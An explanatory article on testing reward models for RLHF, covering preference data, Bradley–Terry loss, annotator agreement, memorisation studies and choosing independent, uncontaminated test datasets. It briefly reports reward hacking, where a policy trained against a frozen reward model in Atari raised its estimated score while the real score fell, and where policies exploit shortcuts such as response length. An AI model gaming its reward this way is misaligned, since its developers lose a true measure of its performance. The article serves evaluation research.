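# Testing reward models on independent preference datasets

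## Reward models, preference data and held-out accuracy

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, meant to reflect how good people would judge the response to be. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, use reward models when they cannot write the goal down as a rule. For example, there is no formula for tact, but most people can read two replies and pick the more tactful one. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores, which they use in place of human judgments because people could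 not read every response produced during training.

There are two common ways to use a reward model's scores to steer a language model, which is called the policy. One is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. If four responses score 0.3, 1.1, −0.2 and 0.8, the user sees the one that scored 1.1.

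Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy's weights. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and PPO adjusts the weights slightly to make high-scoring answers more probable. This process then repeats. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, because a policy optimised hard enough tends to produce bad responses that score well. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied such a penalty at every token (a word or piece of a word) in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper on the InstructGPT models.

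*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mentions that reward models are also used for filtering training data and for rejection sampling, in which developers generate many responses, keep those the reward model ranks highest and train on them. In each of these uses, errors in the reward model carry over into the product.

### How people make a preference dataset

Preference data consists of preference pairs, each containing one prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response an annotator preferred. The preferred response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". Many decisions go into each pair, and the InstructGPT project illustrates most of them.

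The InstructGPT reward model's training data covered 33,000 prompts. Most came from people using an OpenAI web interface, with a cap of 200 per user, and the annotators wrote the rest. More than 96% of the data was in English. Requests to write a piece of text made up 45.6% of the prompts, and chat made up 8.4%. Most responses came from OpenAI models trained on human demonstrations, and some came from policies already trained with PPO. The annotators were about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and for spotting harmful output. They ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each gave between 6 and 36.

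The annotators' instructions matter as much as the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues wrote detailed guidance for each task and answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, the guidance during training was to put helpfulness to the user first. Another team could reasonably have decided otherwise, and its annotators would have labelled some of the same pairs the other way round. The instructions and the criteria people apply are together called the annotation policy.

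Other datasets record preferences differently. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses several of the best-known ones. Anthropic's HH-RLHF records a simple choice between two responses. In HelpSteer3, several annotators grade how strongly they prefer one response. UltraFeedback derives its preferences from ratings by the language model GPT-4 on several dimensions.

### From scores to probabilities

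A preference label is a choice and a reward score is a number, so training needs a rule that connects them. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a hidden positive strength, and the probability that item i beats item j is i's share of their combined strength:

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Reward scores can be negative, so the strength is written as an exponential, p = e^r, where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_i) then leaves

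P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

This is the logistic function, usually written σ, applied to the difference between the two scores.

If the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the reward model's predicted probability that an annotator prefers the chosen response is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 69%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same result. As Lambert points out, adding a constant to every score does not change this probability, so a reward of 1.2 is high or low only relative to another response's score.

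Training adjusts the model so that the labels people actually gave become as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the recorded label:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

For the pair above, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the annotator had picked the other response, the model would have given that label a probability of only 0.31, and the loss would be about 1.17. A pair that the model ranks correctly by a margin of 5 adds less than 0.01 to the loss. Training therefore changes the model mostly in response to pairs that it ranks incorrectly or scores almost equally. The model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of the response into one number.

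### Pairwise accuracy, and why 100% is out of reach

The loss is hard to interpret, so researchers mostly report pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. Accuracy ignores how far apart the two scores are, so the pair above, where the model assigned the chosen response a 69% probability of being preferred, counts the same as it would at 51% or 99%.

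Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define accuracy more formally as a reward model's agreement with the true reward on how to order two responses, for a given prompt and distribution of response pairs. A reward model's accuracy therefore depends on the prompts and responses used to measure it.

A reward model cannot score perfectly on ordinary preference data, because people disagree. InstructGPT's annotators were screened, trained and given instructions, yet they agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. In the earlier *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), people picked the best of four texts. The researchers, who shared an understanding of the task and were trying to be consistent, agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. They agreed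 with their hired labellers on 38% of the sentiment comparisons and 46% of the summaries.

The rate at which annotators agree limits, but does not fully determine, the best accuracy a reward model can reach on their labels. Suppose that 80% of annotators prefer response A to response B, and that the dataset records the choice of one annotator picked at random. A reward model does best by scoring A higher, but the recorded label will contradict it one time in five, so its expected accuracy on such pairs cannot exceed 80%. Two random annotators would agree on these pairs only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). An agreement rate of 72.6% is therefore consistent with a maximum accuracy anywhere from 72.6% to about 84%. The maximum is about 84% if annotators split in the same proportion on every pair, and 72.6% if they are unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest. A reward model that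 scores 75% on single-annotator labels like these may have little room to improve.

More labels per pair raise the limit. With five annotators and a majority vote, the recorded label on an 80–20 pair matches the more common preference about 94% of the time. Even so, the preferences of expert panels can be hard to predict. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had panels of five professional designers compare AI-generated graphic designs. They reported a single-rater ceiling of 74.1%, measured against the rest of the panel, while a small model trained on the data reached 61.1%. The study used images rather than text, but disagreement among judges is a problem for both.

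How often people agree depends on what they are asked to judge. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness alone and 66.53% on safety alone, but 61.65% when they had to give one overall preference. Presumably each of them weighed helpfulness against safety differently.

Some of the disagreement may not reflect preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of behavioural research showing that people answer questions on which they hold no opinion, make up preferences on the spot, and read the same question differently. In the two RLHF datasets they examined, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This is a position paper, but the figure is large enough to matter for testing, because a reward model can lose points for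 disagreeing with a label that would have been different if the dataset's makers had kept a slightly different set of annotators.

### The usual validation

The standard check is to set aside a random part of the dataset, called the held-out split, train the reward model on the rest, and report pairwise accuracy on the held-out split. This is the in-distribution accuracy. Many public datasets come with a test split, and developers often set aside another portion for choosing settings during training. Le and colleagues reserved 10% of the training data for this when a dataset had no validation split.

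In their results, reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, and trained on each dataset's own labels typically scored in the 70s, reaching 72.6% on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, 77.3% on UltraFeedback and 79.3% on HelpSteer3. These scores can't be used to rank the three models, because the datasets differ in how consistent their labels are.

When one ranking yields up to 36 pairs, splitting the pairs at random puts comparisons of the same responses in both the training and test sets, so the test set is no longer independent. Such pairs are so closely related that when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They split their own data by user, so that no user's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets.

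Held-out validation catches a reward model that has only memorised its training pairs. But even with a careful split, the held-out prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, the same models wrote the responses, and the same annotators labelled them under the same instructions. Any regularity peculiar to that dataset helps the reward model on both the training and held-out pairs, and *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) warns that memorised shortcuts of this kind can inflate evaluation scores. Ziegler and colleagues described a version of this problem in 2019, calling it "perilous" to have the same labellers both train a model and grade it. Good grades would show that the model had fitted those particular labellers, including their quirks.

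### What changes between validation and use

A reward model in use encounters conditions that the held-out split did not contain. The prompts, the responses and the annotation policy can each differ.

Prompts differ between datasets because each dataset samples a particular group of people asking for a particular kind of help. Two datasets can share a label such as "helpful" and have little else in common. They may differ in prompt length, for example, and a model validated only on short prompts has not been tested on long ones. Le and colleagues found that the average prompt is 565 tokens long in HelpSteer3 and 162 in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF.

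Responses also differ between datasets: the preferred response averages 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in the HH-RLHF data. Using the reward model further changes the responses it has to score. PPO moves the policy towards responses that score well, so after some training the policy produces responses unlike any in the preference data. Best-of-n sampling has a milder form of the same effect, because it selects the highest-scoring response from each batch. Razin and colleagues note that during RLHF the reward model scores only the current policy's outputs on the training prompts, so accuracy measured on other material may be misleading.

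In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the Anthropic paper behind HH-RLHF, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported that their reward model did badly on some test items in which the worse answer looked helpful and well written but was subtly wrong. Anthropic researchers had written those answers by hand, while all the training responses came from models. Bai, Jones and colleagues thought the reward model might have made these errors because the handwritten answers were unfamiliar. The items were also hard, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

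The annotation policy can differ even within one project. InstructGPT's annotators put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but for the final evaluation Ouyang and colleagues asked for truthfulness and harmlessness to come first, because that was "what we really care about". A reward model that has learned the first policy perfectly will still be wrong about some pairs labelled under the second, because the correct label for those pairs has changed. On unfamiliar prompts or responses, by contrast, the model may fail to apply its criteria properly.

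Leike, Krueger and colleagues listed distributional shift among the main challenges for reward models in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda from DeepMind. Distributional shift is the difference between the data a model learned from and the data it later encounters. They wanted a reward model to be accurate on situations the policy had never visited, so that it could steer the policy towards good ones and away from bad ones. They also thought the problem was more serious for the reward model than for the policy. Further training can sometimes repair a policy that performs badly after a shift, provided the reward model is still sound, but a policy trained on a faulty reward model has nothing to correct it.

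In an experiment with Atari games, researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The reward model's estimate of the agent's performance kept rising while the actual game score fell sharply.

The failure was easy to see in Atari because the games have a score. Conversation doesn't, so a chatbot developer usually has only held-out accuracy to judge a reward model by. Le and colleagues point out that a held-out split shows whether a reward model has learned the preferences in its own dataset, but that a different dataset is needed to show whether what it learned is still useful when the prompts, responses and labelling change. The question is how well held-out accuracy predicts accuracy on preference data from other sources.

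## Working out what the held-out score reflects

A clean held-out split prevents a reward model from scoring well by memorising preference pairs, but the model can still score well by learning regularities of the whole dataset, such as a tendency for the longer response to win. The worry that held-out accuracy measures memorisation as much as agreement with people's preferences fails to distinguish these two problems.

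### Memorised pairs do not raise the score

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined memorisation in a way that makes this precise. Pick one labelled example from the training data, then train the model many times with that example and many times without it. The amount of memorisation is

mem = P(correct on the example, trained with it) − P(correct on the example, trained without it)

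If a model gets an example right 95% of the time after training on it and 60% of the time when trained without it, the example's memorisation is 0.35. Feldman showed that average memorisation over the training set equals, in expectation, the model's accuracy on its training data minus its accuracy on new data from the same source. If a reward model ranks 95% of its training pairs and 72% of its held-out pairs correctly, memorised labels account for the 23-point difference, and 72% is its accuracy without them.

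Held-out accuracy can even fall as a reward model memorises its training pairs. For *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova trained reward models on two datasets. Held-out accuracy was highest after one pass through the training data, at 65% on one dataset and 72% on the other. They continued to three passes to study memorisation, and the models fitted their training pairs more closely while held-out accuracy fell to 63% and 69%.

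All this assumes a clean split, with no prompts or responses shared between the training pairs and the held-out pairs.

### A rule that always picks the longer response

A crude rule is enough to show the effect of a dataset regularity. It ignores the prompt and the content, and gives the longer response the higher score. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which annotators preferred the longer response, which Le and colleagues counted in six datasets. The rule would score about 59% on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, known as Anthropic Helpful, and 56% on both HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback. On three datasets about harmlessness it would do worse than guessing, with 43% on Anthropic Harmless (the other part of HH-RLHF), 38% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 34% on RAIL. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as half a correct answer, and under that convention pairs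 of equal length would add a little to each figure.

Testing on the held-out split of Anthropic Helpful could not expose this rule, because it would score 59% on both the training and held-out pairs. Equal scores would mean no memorisation in Feldman's sense. On Anthropic Harmless, the rule's score would drop 16 points, even though the same company collected both datasets.

Real reward models presumably mix rules like this with better judgement. Imagine one that ranks 85% of pairs correctly when annotators chose the longer response, and 55% when they chose the shorter one. Its accuracy on Anthropic Helpful would be

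0.59 × 85% + 0.41 × 55% = 72.7%

which is a normal score for that dataset. On a dataset with RAIL's mix of lengths, the same model would score

0.34 × 85% + 0.66 × 55% = 65.2%

even if it handled each type of pair exactly as well as before. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs where the longer response won and pairs where the shorter one won takes no extra training, so it is a good first check.

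A reward model can be right to prefer a longer response. Someone asking for help may want the extra detail, while a brief refusal may be the best answer to a dangerous request. Length becomes a shortcut when the reward model favours longer responses regardless of the prompt.

### Measuring what reward models memorise

Length is easy to check because people already suspect it. Verhoeven and colleagues wanted to know which other features of a dataset reward models pick up, and they started from counterfactual memorisation. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) had introduced this measure to separate the memorising of particular texts from "common" memorisation, such as general knowledge. Applied to a preference pair, it is

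CM = average P(chosen beats rejected) among models trained on the pair − the same average among models not trained on it

where the Bradley–Terry model supplies each probability. Take a pair in which someone preferred a one-word answer to a long one. If the models that trained on it give the chosen response an average probability of 0.90, and the other models give it 0.35, its counterfactual memorisation is 0.55. The models rank it correctly only after seeing it.

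A pair with averages of 0.95 and 0.93 has a counterfactual memorisation of only 0.02, because the models could predict the answer from the rest of the data. A pair with averages of 0.12 and 0.10 also scores 0.02, but the models usually get it wrong whether or not they were trained on it. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore analysed the two averages separately as well as the difference.

Leaving out one example at a time would be far too slow. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated that it would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. They instead trained models on random subsets of the data, so that every run gave information about every example, whether or not the subset contained it. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they trained 2,000 models, each on 70% of the images.

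Fine-tuning language models takes a lot of compute, so Verhoeven and colleagues did only 25 runs per dataset. Each pair was in the training data for 20 runs and left out of the other five. They kept all of a user's pairs together, so that no model was tested on preferences from a user whose other preferences it had trained on. They also searched for an arrangement in which no two users were left out of the same run more than three times in five, because the method cannot separate the effects of two users who are always left out together.

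The reward models were fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model with about a billion parameters. Both datasets record people's preferences among responses to prompts they wrote themselves. PRISM supplied 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 users, with responses from 21 language models. The English part of Community Alignment supplied 137,000 pairs from about 770 users, with all responses from a single model.

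Verhoeven and colleagues next looked for what the memorised pairs had in common. They described each response with 84 features, including length, emotion, politeness, flattery and refusal, and added the datasets' records about users and response models. They trained a small neural network to predict, from the differences between the two responses, how well the reward models did on a pair. They judged the predictions by R², the share of the variation between pairs that the features explain. For PRISM, R² was 0.56 for pairs the reward models had trained on, 0.52 for the same pairs when held out, and 0.39 for counterfactual memorisation. For Community Alignment, the figures were 0.63, 0.38 and 0.33.

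An R² of 0.52 on held-out pairs means that the features explain about half of the variation in how well the reward models do from pair to pair. It does not mean that half of the held-out accuracy comes from shortcuts. Verhoeven and colleagues did not divide the score in that way, so their results cannot support the claim that the score measures memorisation "as much as" alignment.

### Margins, response models, recruitment and length

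The table shows how much, on average, each of the main groups of features moved the network's predictions in either direction. A higher number means a more important group.

| Feature group | PRISM, trained on | PRISM, held out | Community Alignment, trained on | Community Alignment, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How strongly users preferred the chosen response | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Which model wrote each response | 0.47 | 0.44 | one model only | one model only |
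| Who the user was | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The strength of a preference, or margin, affected the reward models' performance much more on training pairs than on held-out pairs. In PRISM, where users scored each response from 1 to 100, performance on training pairs rose steadily with the margin, but on held-out pairs the margin made little difference except at the extremes. The models were apparently memorising pairs with an obvious winner, even though they should have been able to get those pairs right without memorisation.

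Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation and attribute it to the training loss. Raising the probability that a model assigns to the correct ranking of a pair from 70% to 95% cuts the loss on that pair from 0.36 to 0.05 but does not change pairwise accuracy. The training objective for PRISM included the margin, which may partly explain the result there. However, the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the reward models had no direct access to margins.

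The most important feature in PRISM was which of the 21 models wrote each response. The reward models were not given this information, but the 21 models have recognisable styles, and the reward models learned which ones people tend to like. Their ranking of the 21 models closely matched the users' ranking, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.81 to 0.85. On held-out pairs, they did badly when a user had preferred a response from a usually unpopular model.

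Favoring responses from better models is a reasonable strategy within PRISM, since those models write better responses more often. It would be useless in best-of-n sampling, where all n responses come from one policy. The reward models did worse on PRISM pairs whose two responses came from the same model, and the drop was largest on pairs they had trained on.

On Community Alignment, the reward models unexpectedly did much worse on held-out pairs from people with at most a secondary education, who made up 14% of the users. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and the rest in English proficiency or in the topics they raised, but found that nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's makers ran to reach less educated people. They conclude that the models had memorised an artefact of how the dataset was built. That may be right,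 but education and recruitment wave overlap too closely in this dataset to separate their effects. The results would look the same if less educated users simply wanted different things from a chatbot.

Unlike margins, length and compliance mattered more on held-out pairs than on training pairs. On pairs they had not seen, the reward models tended to favour the longer, more complex response and the one that did what the user asked. They ranked exceptions correctly mainly after training on them. A separate analysis, in which an algorithm proposed the features, found the same pattern in PRISM, where the most heavily memorised pairs were ones in which the user had preferred a very brief answer, sometimes a single word. It found much less in Community Alignment, where one model had written all the responses and they differed in subtler ways.

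This third result matters most for transfer. A reward model that falls back on length and compliance when judging unfamiliar pairs will score well on data where longer, more compliant responses are usually preferred, but badly on datasets like RAIL, where the shorter response is preferred about two-thirds of the time.

One weakness of the study is that its regressions show which features are associated with good or bad performance, but not what causes it. Another is that some feature groups explain very little on their own, according to the appendix. Response-model identity alone explains 2% of the variation in counterfactual memorisation on PRISM, and length and complexity explain about 1%. Either these groups matter mostly in combination with other features, or the averages in the table overstate their importance.

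Five hold-outs per pair is also very few. If each hold-out gave only a right or wrong answer, the standard error for a single pair could be as large as 0.22. Feldman and Zhang had about 600 hold-outs per image on ImageNet, for which the maximum would be about 0.02. The score of any one pair is therefore unreliable, although the noise averages out over thousands of pairs.

The models were small too. Verhoeven and colleagues ran a reduced version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model and got strongly correlated results, with slightly more memorisation. This is somewhat reassuring, but many reward models in use are far larger.

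### When memorising individual pairs helps

A high counterfactual memorisation score does not necessarily mean that something has gone wrong. Feldman argued that models sometimes have to memorise individual examples to do well on new ones. Natural data contain a long tail of rare kinds of example, and a training set will hold only one instance of many of them. Memorising that instance helps if its kind will turn up again, but gains nothing if it is a one-off. A single example is not enough to distinguish these cases, so the best strategy is to memorise both.

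Feldman calculated how much a model's error rate would rise without memorisation in one case. In this case, 50,000 examples are drawn from 50,000 kinds, and the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples will be the only one of their kind, and a model that fails to fit them will have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable.

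Feldman and Zhang tested the idea on real images. About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing those images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 points for the same number of random images. The memorised images therefore contributed more to test accuracy than average, although some were outliers or had the wrong label.

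The brief answers in PRISM that reward models memorised could be useful in the same way. People seldom prefer a one-word reply, but it may be exactly right when someone asks for a yes or no, and a model that remembers one such case may do better on the next. The removal experiment, which Verhoeven and colleagues did not run, would help settle this. A developer would remove the most heavily memorised pairs, retrain, and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random pairs.

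Memorising labels probably helps less with preference data than with photographs. In Feldman's analysis, the value of memorising a label shrinks as the gap between its chances of being right and wrong narrows. That gap is 0.6 when annotators split 80–20 on a pair, but only 0.1 when they split 55–45, so memorising one annotator's choice is then hardly better than memorising a coin toss. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, warns that memorising errors can harm a model when many labels are wrong. *SoK* (2023), another review, points out that a measure of memorisation cannot distinguish useful rare examples from mislabelled ones.

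Feldman's argument also covers only individual examples, so it gives no reason to want a reward model that judges thousands of pairs by recognising who wrote the responses.

### Regrouping the held-out split

Developers can learn a lot about their own reward model from a simpler experiment. They train the same model on several splits of one dataset and compare the held-out accuracies. Each split groups the data by a different attribute and keeps each group entirely in either the training set or the held-out set. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing on held-out groups of users or held-out response models.

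| Split | What is new in the test pairs | What a fall in accuracy suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, by pair | The pair itself | This is the baseline | |
| By prompt | Prompts, and usually responses | The random split leaked answers between related pairs | Less variety in the training prompts |
| By annotator | The people choosing | The model fitted individual tastes or habits | Some annotators are harder to predict |
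| By response model | The writing styles | The model relies on recognising who wrote a response | Fewer training pairs, or closer contests |

The comparison is fairer if the training sets are the same size, because a model trained on less data will usually do worse anyway. Where possible, developers should also divide the data into, say, five parts and hold out each in turn. Every pair is then used for testing once under each split, so differences in difficulty between pairs cancel out.

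A small fall in the score means little, because with 2,000 test pairs and an accuracy near 70%, chance alone can move the score by about two points in either direction. The uncertainty is larger when a few annotators supply most of the test pairs.

A split **by prompt** puts all pairs with the same prompt on the same side. In a dataset of conversations, each whole conversation should stay together, because later turns repeat the earlier ones. Suppose an annotator ranked response A above B and B above C. A random split might put "A beats B" and "B beats C" in the training data and "A beats C" in the test. The model can then get the test pair right by combining the two training pairs, without judging the responses. Any drop in accuracy from the random split to this one shows how much of the random-split score came from such leaks, and the lower figure is the one to report as in-distribution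 accuracy.

Even a clean prompt split draws its test prompts from the same source as its training prompts. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) changed the source as well. They trained on people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then tested on the same people's preferences between summaries of news articles. Any dataset that records the source or topic of its prompts allows a similar split.

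**Splitting by annotator** puts all of one person's choices in either the training set or the held-out set. The best evidence that this matters comes from older language tasks. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested a model on crowdworkers it had not trained on, using three datasets of questions or sentences the workers had written. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random splits of the same size for all five groups of workers tested. On the other two datasets, it fell in about half of the cases, by up to 10 points on one and 5 on the other.

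*What Gives the Answer Away?* (2020) reports a similar result for questions about television clips, where nine out of ten splits by annotator lowered accuracy. The effect may be smaller in preference data, because preference annotators often only choose between responses that a language model wrote, whereas Geva's workers wrote the text that the model had to judge.

A lower held-out score could also mean that the held-out annotators' examples were hard. To check this, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of a held-out worker's examples into the training data, keeping its size constant, and tested again on the rest. If the examples were hard, training on a few of them should not help much. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had needed to adapt to those workers. On MNLI, the largest of the three datasets, accuracy barely changed, which pointed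 to difficulty instead.

Research on personalised reward models, which adapt to individual users, already reports accuracy separately for seen and unseen users, as *LoRe* (2025) does. But in both *LoRe* and *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), the "unseen" users first give the model a few examples of their preferences, so these figures are closer to Geva's check than to the test needed here, on users who have given the model no examples.

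If a model does benefit from familiarity with its annotators, developers still have to work out what it learned about them. It may have learned a careless habit, such as always choosing the first response, or a real difference in values, which nobody should want to train away. Developers can look for careless habits by grouping annotators according to how they work. *Cascading Biases* (2022) did this with crowdworkers who tended to take shortcuts, and found that models trained on their examples usually generalised worse than models trained on a random set of workers. With preference data, a developer could train on the annotators who choose the longer response most often and test on everyone else.

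In a split by response model, responses from certain language models appear only in the test pairs. This is the most direct check for the problem Verhoeven and colleagues found in PRISM, but it also wastes the most data. If a dataset pairs up 21 models at random and a developer holds out five, only 57% of the pairs have no response from a held-out model and can stay in the training data. In fewer than 5%, both responses come from held-out models, which is the strictest test. The remaining 38% mix the two and are best scored separately, because the reward model could still get them right by recognising the response model it saw in training. The training set in the random split used for comparison has to shrink to 57% of the pairs as well.

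A dataset with a single response model, like Community Alignment, can't be split this way, so the alternative is to generate new responses. Lin and colleagues kept the test prompts from UltraFeedback, had two versions of LLaMA3-8B answer them, and asked GPT-4 to label the new pairs under the original procedure. This changes the writing style while keeping the prompts and the annotation policy fixed.

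Randomly damaging the existing responses takes less work, but the results are harder to interpret. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which replacing some words with random ones cut a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.69%. The replacements could also have changed which response was better, in which case some of the apparent errors would be due to outdated labels.

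If accuracy does not drop on any of these splits, the reward model probably does not depend much on particular prompts, annotators or response models, but it may still depend on something they all share. For example, if the longer response wins 59% of the time for every annotator, kind of prompt and response model, a rule that picks the longer response will score 59% on all four splits. To detect this kind of dependence, developers need labels that other people collected under other instructions.

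## Choosing independent test datasets and checking for overlap

A transfer test needs a source dataset, which was used to train the reward model, and a target dataset, which was not. The two have to be independent, because any pattern they share will raise the model's score on both.

### What independence requires

The prompts should come from different people who wanted different kinds of help. Removing duplicates is not enough, since two samples from one chat website will have much the same mix of users and topics. The responses should come from different language models, because a reward model may have learned which models' responses people tend to like, as happened with PRISM. The annotators should also be different people, preferably working for a different organisation. The two halves of HH-RLHF are not independent by this standard, even though their instructions differ, because Anthropic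 collected both in one project.

The two datasets should also have different annotation instructions, but not conflicting ones. The test cannot detect a model that has learned something peculiar to its training instructions if both datasets used them, but even a good reward model will fail if the instructions conflict. Le and colleagues sorted their datasets into two broad categories, helpfulness and harmlessness, and tested transfer only within each category.

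Finally, the same AI judge should not have shaped both the training and test datasets. *RewardBench*, for years the standard benchmark for reward models, has a weakness of this kind. In its maths items, the preferred answer often puts the final result in a LaTeX box, while the rejected answer puts it after the words "# Answer". *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that this favours reward models trained on preference data generated by GPT-4, because they can pick the right answer from its formatting.

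Two datasets can also be linked indirectly if a judge trained on one labels the other. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes the 81,973 pairs used to train Skywork AI's first reward models. ArmoRM, an earlier reward model, labelled 73% of them. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), ArmoRM had itself been trained on Preference 700K, a mixture of eight public datasets that includes HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback. Testing a first-generation Skywork model on HH-RLHF therefore partly tests what it learned from ArmoRM, even though none of its own training pairs came from HH-RLHF.

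Choosing a test dataset starts with listing everything that went into the reward model, including the training data of any AI judge. For some models, few public datasets will qualify as independent. The second Skywork series drew on more than 40 public sources. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

### Six general datasets

HH-RLHF, HelpSteer3, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF are common choices. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) differs from these in that it consists of Reddit comments, labelled by readers' votes. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) also differs, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* (Frick, Li and colleagues) introduced PPE specifically for testing.

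The table gives Le and colleagues' counts of training and test pairs for the datasets they used. Lengths are their averages in tokens, and a dash means they did not measure that dataset. The overall sizes of UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF come from *CleanRM* (2026).

| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Size | Test pairs | Prompt length | Preferred response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpful | People choosing between two responses | 115,396 training pairs | 2,332 | 162 | 56 |
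| HH-RLHF, harmless | People choosing between two responses | 42,254 training pairs | 2,298 | 149 | 38 |
| HelpSteer3 | Several people grading the strength of preference | 17,708 training pairs | 915 | 565 | 389 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4, rating several qualities | About 64,000 prompts | 1,728 | 182 | 275 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People judging helpfulness and harmlessness | Over 30,000 dialogues | 1,222 | 61 | 82 |
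| SHP | Reddit readers, by voting | About 385,000 pairs | – | – | – |
| PPE, human preferences | Chatbot Arena visitors, by voting | 16,038 pairs | 16,038 | – | – |

HH-RLHF is large and well known, but its responses are short and come from older models. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a chat model, scored the dataset with a Skywork reward model, and both the chosen and the rejected responses received negative scores on average. This is weak evidence, because scores for different prompts are not strictly comparable, but it is consistent with most of the dataset's pairs comparing two mediocre answers. A reward model used to train a current policy has to choose between good answers.

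HelpSteer3 has longer, harder prompts and human labels, which makes it a good test set for a model trained on UltraFeedback. However, its test split has only 915 pairs, so at an accuracy near 70%, chance alone can move the score by about three points in either direction, compared with less than one point on PPE.

PPE's pairs include responses from 20 language models and prompts in more than 121 languages. A reward model trained only on English may do badly on the non-English pairs, so it makes sense to report results on the English pairs separately. PPE is not an independent test of a model trained on another release of Arena votes, even if no pair appears in both. The second part of PPE has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, labeled for correctness instead of preference. These prompts come from existing public benchmarks, so they are more likely to have leaked into training data.

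SHP differs most from the other datasets because people wrote its responses as well as judging them, so a reward model cannot do well on it by recognising a popular language model's style. But Reddit readers may vote for a joke or an anecdote that nobody would want from a chatbot, which makes a low score on SHP alone hard to interpret.

Two papers can report accuracy on the same dataset but use different tests, because some datasets contain more than one label that could serve as the preference. PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, records helpfulness, harmlessness, 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Le and colleagues used it to test whether a model prefers the safer response, while *CleanRM* used the severity level as the preference.

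### Checking for overlap: Skywork and RewardBench

Even a well-chosen test dataset can give misleading results if it overlaps with the training data. In the best-documented case in reward modelling, the training data for the first Skywork models shared prompts with RewardBench. Those models held first and seventh place on the benchmark's leaderboard in October 2024. Nathan Lambert described the overlap in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)* and published the script for finding it.

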